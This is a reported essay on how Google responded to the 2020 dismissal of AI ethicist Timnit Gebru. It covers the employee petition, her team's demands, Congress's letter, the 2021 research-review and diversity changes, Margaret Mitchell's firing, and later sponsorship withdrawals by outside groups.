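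Alkhatib's worry soon had some support. Nicholas Carlini, a Google researcher, complained in an internal email that company lawyers had altered a paper on language models that came out after Gebru's removal. He compared this to "Big Brother stepping in" and wrote that the lawyers had played down the problems the paper reported and removed references to Google's own technology.

Not everyone who sympathised with the petitioners thought their demands would solve the problem. Meredith Whittaker, one of the organisers of the 2018 walkout, told Vice that companies "can spike any research they want". She thought research integrity standards might help but would not be enough, because Google would still be the one applying any guidelines it wrote. She thought researchers and Google employees needed to unionise. In April 2021, some of the founding editors of a new AI ethics journal proposed that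 industry researchers disclose who had vetted their work and how, and that companies set up ways for staff to report interference.

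## What did Google do, and how did the campaign continue?

Google declined to comment on the petition when Kahn asked about it on 4 December 2020. It first responded more broadly five days later, in a memo from Sundar Pichai to all staff. Engadget's *Google will investigate the controversial exit of a top AI ethicist* quoted the memo as saying, "I've heard the reaction to Dr. Gebru's departure loud and clear". Pichai apologised that her departure had led some employees to doubt their place at Google, and promised a review. According to CBS News' *Google CEO Says Company Will Review Abrupt Exit Of AI Scholar*, he wanted to know how the company could have "led a more respectful process".

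Pichai apologised for the effect on staff but did not say that removing Gebru had been wrong. In The Hill's *Google CEO says company will review disputed dismissal of top AI researcher* (2020), Gebru replied that she saw "no plans for accountability". She objected in particular to his suggestion that Google might learn better "de-escalation strategies", and told VentureBeat that the memo was "dehumanizing" and an attempt to cast her as an angry Black woman. Pichai may have meant that managers should have calmed the situation, but he did not specify.

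### The team's letter and the letter from Congress

Gebru's team asked for much more than the petitioners had. *Google workers escalate fight over ouster of top A.I. researcher* (Eidelson and Bergen, 2020) reported that Alex Hanna sent Pichai and other executives a letter on behalf of the Ethical AI team on 16 December. The team wanted Google to offer Gebru her job back "at a higher level" and remove Megan Kacholia from its reporting line, and it wanted Kacholia and Jeff Dean to apologise to Gebru. WCLK's *Google AI Team Demands Ousted Black Researcher Be Rehired And Promoted* (2020) added that the team accused Kacholia of bypassing Samy Bengio, its direct supervisor, to fire Gebru. The team also asked Google to stop calling the departure a resignation, to give its leaders racial literacy training, and not to punish anyone who had supported Gebru.

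The team's demands about research were also more specific. They gave Google until the end of March 2021 to clarify its review of sensitive papers, according to VentureBeat, and wanted a public guarantee of research integrity that covered areas tied to the company's business, such as large language models. Reuters revealed in December 2020 that Google had added a "sensitive topics" review for papers on dozens of subjects, including China and bias in its own services. BusinessLIVE's *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals* (2021) recounted that internal reviewers had told researchers to avoid portraying Google's technology negatively in at least three AI papers.

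Nine members of Congress, led by Representative Yvette Clarke and Senator Ron Wyden, also wrote to Pichai. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Cory Booker were among those who signed. *Continued repercussions from Google's firing of Dr. Timnit Gebru* (alphabetworkers, 2020) reproduced MIT Technology Review's 17 December account of the letter. The members asked for a concrete plan on bias in language models, corporate influence over AI research, and Google's lack of diversity. They also requested the company's current policy on reviewing research and details of its inquiry into Gebru's exit. The letter could not compel Google to answer, but Google had some reason to take it seriously because Clarke had already sponsored a bill to regulate algorithms.

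### What Google changed in February 2021

Google's first step, on 18 February 2021, was to put ten teams working on AI ethics, fairness and accessibility under Marian Croak, a vice president of engineering who would report to Dean. The new group had about 100 researchers. Fortune (2021) reported that Kacholia would no longer oversee the Ethical AI team, which was one of the team's requests. The team had also asked to keep Bengio as its manager, but he resigned in April.

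Croak is Black and did pioneering work on carrying voice calls over the internet, though Axios' *Google tweaks diversity, research policies following inquiry* (2021) noted that none of her work related directly to ethical AI. She said that the field had become polarised and that she wanted people to talk "in a more diplomatic way". Bloomberg had reported her appointment the night before staff heard about it, and members of the team complained that Google kept blindsiding them.

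On 19 February Google told employees it had finished its review of Gebru's departure. Outside lawyers had carried out the review, but the company would not say what they had found. Dean wrote in a memo that Google "could have and should have handled this situation with more sensitivity", and said he was sorry, though NDTV noted that he did not apologise to Gebru directly.

The memo set out new rules for staff departures, diversity and research. Human resources specialists would review "sensitive" exits, and Google would more than double the staff who work on retaining employees. KTVZ's *Google rethinks how it handles 'sensitive' employee exits after controversy* reported that progress on diversity and inclusion would count in the performance evaluations of everyone at vice-president level or above, and Axios reported that it would also affect their pay. Google would report quarterly to Alphabet's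 board on its diversity goals.

Gebru commented that she had sent an email asking for things and lost her job, and that Google then decided to do some of them "without holding anyone accountable". Her point is fair as far as diversity goes, because her email to colleagues had complained that managers faced no consequences, and the new evaluations were an attempt to create some.

Dean promised a single process for research from start to finish, with clearer guidance on the steps and who was accountable for each. At a staff meeting the same day, which Reuters heard in a recording, he said the sensitive topics review "is and was confusing". He had asked Zoubin Ghahramani, a senior research director, to clarify the rules. Maggie Johnson, the research division's chief operating officer, said teams were already trying out a questionnaire that would assess each project's risks and guide its authors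 through review. Google would introduce it by the end of June, and most papers would need no extra vetting. According to The Star's *Google pledges changes to research oversight after internal revolt* (2021), the executives said they were trying to regain trust.

The clearer rules could still restrict research. Bloomberg reported that one of Dean's February memos gave Google's lawyers a permanent role in advising research leaders on sensitive work. Dean also told the ethics researchers to offer solutions when they raised problems. Google said he expected them to discuss existing remedies, not invent new ones. Dean had made the same objection to the Stochastic Parrots paper and was now applying it to the team's future work.

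### Why did Google fire Mitchell?

Google fired Margaret Mitchell, the Ethical AI team's other leader, on the day it announced the results of its review. It had locked her out of its systems five weeks earlier. A source told Axios that she had been using automated scripts to search her messages for examples of discrimination against Gebru. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that she had sent her emails with Gebru about their experiences of discrimination to a personal Google Drive account and other email addresses.

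Google told Axios, in *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021), that Mitchell had committed several violations of its code of conduct and security policies, including taking confidential business documents and other employees' private data. Bloomberg's *Google fires researcher Meg Mitchell, escalating AI saga* (2021) quoted tweets in which Mitchell wrote that Gebru's firing had traumatised the team and that "we are being increasingly punished for that trauma". Mitchell's lawyers said that Google fired her after she raised concerns about race and gender equity.

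Both accounts could be true, since Mitchell may have broken the rules on copying files to gather evidence against the company. To show retaliation, she would need evidence that Google treated her more harshly than it would have treated someone who copied similar files for another reason, and neither side has published any. The dismissal still undid much of any goodwill the apology and the reorganisation might have earned.

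### Did Google meet the three demands?

Google partly met the demand for a meeting. Within days of Gebru's removal, Dean and Kacholia met researchers and the Black Googlers Network, an employee group, with Croak as moderator. Google told Bloomberg that Dean had also held large meetings and emailed the whole research organisation several times. People inside the company said he had not responded to requests to talk one-to-one. None of these reports shows that the managers explained to the Ethical AI team, step by step, how they had decided to reject the paper. The team's letter, written after the meeting with Croak, suggests the team was still far from satisfied.

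Google mostly did not meet the demand for public transparency. Dean had given his reasons for rejecting the paper in the first days of the dispute, but Google added little afterwards. The review could have supplied the missing names and dates, but Google kept the findings private.

The petitioners' demand on research integrity called for "clear guidelines" and an "unequivocal commitment" to academic freedom. The questionnaire and the single approval process were steps towards the guidelines, but Google made no progress on academic freedom. In its report on the memo, NDTV noted that Dean did not say whether the ethics team could critically examine the technologies Google used in its own products, the question the Stochastic Parrots paper had raised. Similar uncertainty affected the team's earlier study of whether Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, detected pedestrians of different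 skin tones equally well. Waymo let the study continue after Gebru left, but would look at the results before deciding whether the researchers could publish.

Even this progress is hard to attribute to the petition. The best evidence for its influence is that Pichai said he had heard the reaction "loud and clear" when more than 2,000 employees had already signed. But the reaction also included heavy press coverage, angry tweets from Gebru's colleagues and their public statement of 7 December. Two employees later quit over her removal, including a director who had worked at Google for 16 years. Dean's approval rating among his staff on diversity and inclusion fell 27 percentage points in a year, to 62%, in internal polling that Bloomberg saw.

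The content of the February changes suggests that other pressure influenced Google more than the petition did. The petitioners had not asked for diversity targets, new rules on departures or a different manager for the team. The clarification of sensitive reviews matched their third demand, but the team's letter had made the same request more precisely and set a deadline, which Google missed by about three months. Members of Congress had also asked about the review policy. A source told VentureBeat that, before firing Gebru, Google had discussed putting its fairness teams under one leader.

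A Google spokesperson told VentureBeat that the diversity changes reflected the needs of the organisation and were not a response to "any particular team at Google Research". The spokesperson thus denied the influence of Gebru's team, but did not mention the thousands of other employees who had signed. The explanation also fits poorly with Dean's memo, which announced the changes at the end of a review of her departure. The petitioners probably helped persuade Google's leaders that they had to act, while other people had more influence on what they did.

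In May 2021 Croak announced that Google would double its AI ethics research staff to 200 over the coming years and increase the group's budget. She gave no timetable or budget figure. One employee told Tech Brew (2021) that without big changes there was "no way for Google to retain its research credibility", particularly in ethical AI.

### Was the petition aimed at the right people?

Bruce Hahne of alphabetworkers had criticised the petition's strategy in its first week. Its demands were all addressed to Google, and he wrote that, like those of the 2018 walkout, they amounted to "Google, do better". He thought the company would not reform unless outsiders penalised it for failing to. He suggested that large investors consider suing over its workplace culture, that historically Black colleges warn their students about working there, and that the local members of Congress speak out.

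By late December he considered two of his three ideas to have come true. One was the congressional letter, though the members who led it were not the local ones he had named. The other was that HBCU 20x20, a jobs network for students and graduates of historically Black colleges, had decided to end its partnership with Google and advise against working there. Neither event shows that the petition worked. HBCU 20x20 acted after April Christina Curley, a former diversity recruiter at Google, said publicly that a manager had called her Baltimore accent a disability and that the company had later fired her.

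Hahne also criticised the lack of visible support from groups inside Google, but some had voiced their support internally. VentureBeat later obtained the team's letter to management, which endorsed letters of support from Google's Black Researchers group and a diversity working group. These internal statements put some pressure on managers but gave outsiders no public statement to support. When the Alphabet Workers Union announced itself in January 2021, it cited Gebru's dismissal as one of its reasons for forming.

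### How did the campaign put pressure on Google from outside?

The first prominent institution to act was the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), where Bender and her co-authors were about to present the Stochastic Parrots paper. Shortly after Mitchell's dismissal, its organisers suspended Google as a sponsor of the 2021 meeting. Michael Ekstrand, who co-chaired sponsorship, told VentureBeat that Google's money "would not be in the best interests of the community". Gebru had co-founded the conference, and Mitchell was one of its programme chairs.

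The suspension was limited. Google's researchers could still attend and present their work, and its sister company DeepMind remained a sponsor. Ekstrand told Times Higher Education that Google would be on an "equal footing" with other organisations when the conference chose sponsors for the following year. The suspension probably cost Google very little money, but it was more damaging to the company's reputation because researchers in the field had publicly decided not to be associated with it.

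On 8 March Google Walkout for Real Change published a second statement. *Google Employees Demand Stronger Whistleblower Protections for AI Researchers* (Schweller, 2021) gives its title as "The Future Must Be Ethical: #MakeAIEthical". The group had come to share Hahne's view, and this time it largely gave up on persuading Google. It wrote that the company was "not committed to making itself better" and that organised workers would have to hold it accountable, with support from researchers and social movements.

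Inside Higher Ed reported that the group asked academic conferences to turn down sponsorship from companies that retaliated against researchers. The group also asked conferences to require companies to submit their publication approval policies with their papers, and to refuse to review any paper that corporate lawyers had edited. It asked universities to stop taking Google's money until the company accepted research integrity standards that outsiders could enforce. This went well beyond the petition's third demand, which left enforcement to Google.

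The rule on lawyers would have been hard to apply fairly. A lawyer may remove a trade secret or tone down a finding, and reviewers often could not tell which had happened. A strict ban would also have forced conferences to reject papers by researchers who had protested against lawyers' changes, such as Nicholas Carlini. Requiring companies to disclose their approval policies was the more practical idea, since it would let readers judge how far to trust a paper without shutting out its authors.

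The group also asked state and national lawmakers to protect researchers who report harmful technology. Gebru had asked on Twitter, days before her removal, whether anyone was working on such a law. A week before the group's request, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, had also recommended protection for workers who raise concerns about irresponsible AI development. Whistleblower Network News reported that Trillium, an investment firm with about $140 million of Alphabet shares, then asked the company for stronger whistleblower protections, a milder step than the lawsuit Hahne had imagined.

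Students tried to put pressure on Google's recruitment through the #RecruitMeNot pledge, *Stop the Tech-Talent Pipeline!*, which No Tech For Tyrants launched after Mitchell's dismissal. The pledge's page shows 719 supporters. Google is large enough to replace that many applicants easily, unless they included people it particularly wanted. The pledge was to last until Google had "truly met" the petition's demands, but the demands were too vague for students to agree on when that had happened.

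The clearest link back to the petition came on 10 May 2021, when Black in AI, Queer in AI, and Widening NLP (2021), which support under-represented researchers in AI and language technology, announced that they were ending Google's sponsorship. They condemned the dismissals of Gebru, Mitchell and Curley, urged the company to change its research practices, "starting with the changes demanded by Google Walkout", and invited its leaders to a meeting. Black in AI's support was unsurprising because Gebru had co-founded it, but losing a wealthy sponsor was a real sacrifice for organisations like these, whereas most outsiders had given up nothing by signing the petition.

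Luke Stark, who studies the social effects of AI at the University of Western Ontario, also turned down a $60,000 grant from Google. In an interview with CNET that May, Dean acknowledged that the company had taken a "reputational hit" among people interested in AI ethics. In June, members of Congress demanded an audit of racial equity at Alphabet. Rep. Jan Schakowsky cited Gebru's firing and said that "the time for apologies is over" in a statement published by Rep. Clarke's office.

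### Google's commitments since then

Google later weakened some commitments the petitioners had wanted it to strengthen. In February 2025 it rewrote its AI Principles and dropped its pledges not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms, though it kept the aim of avoiding unfair bias. The same week it told staff it would no longer set hiring targets for under-represented groups.

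Publication also became harder in at least one part of the company. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind, which had absorbed the Google Brain lab two years earlier, was delaying "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months and vetting research more strictly. Its main motive was to keep discoveries from competitors, whereas the 2020 dispute was about criticism of the technology. But the effect on researchers who want to publish is similar, and they have far less than the unequivocal academic freedom that the petitioners demanded.

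Simon & Schuster lists Gebru's book, *Deep Unlearning*, for publication on 16 February 2027 and describes it as part memoir and part manifesto, covering her time at Google among other subjects. She could settle one old question by printing the email to Kacholia in which she set out her conditions. She is less likely to know who decided to stop the paper, since Google never told her.
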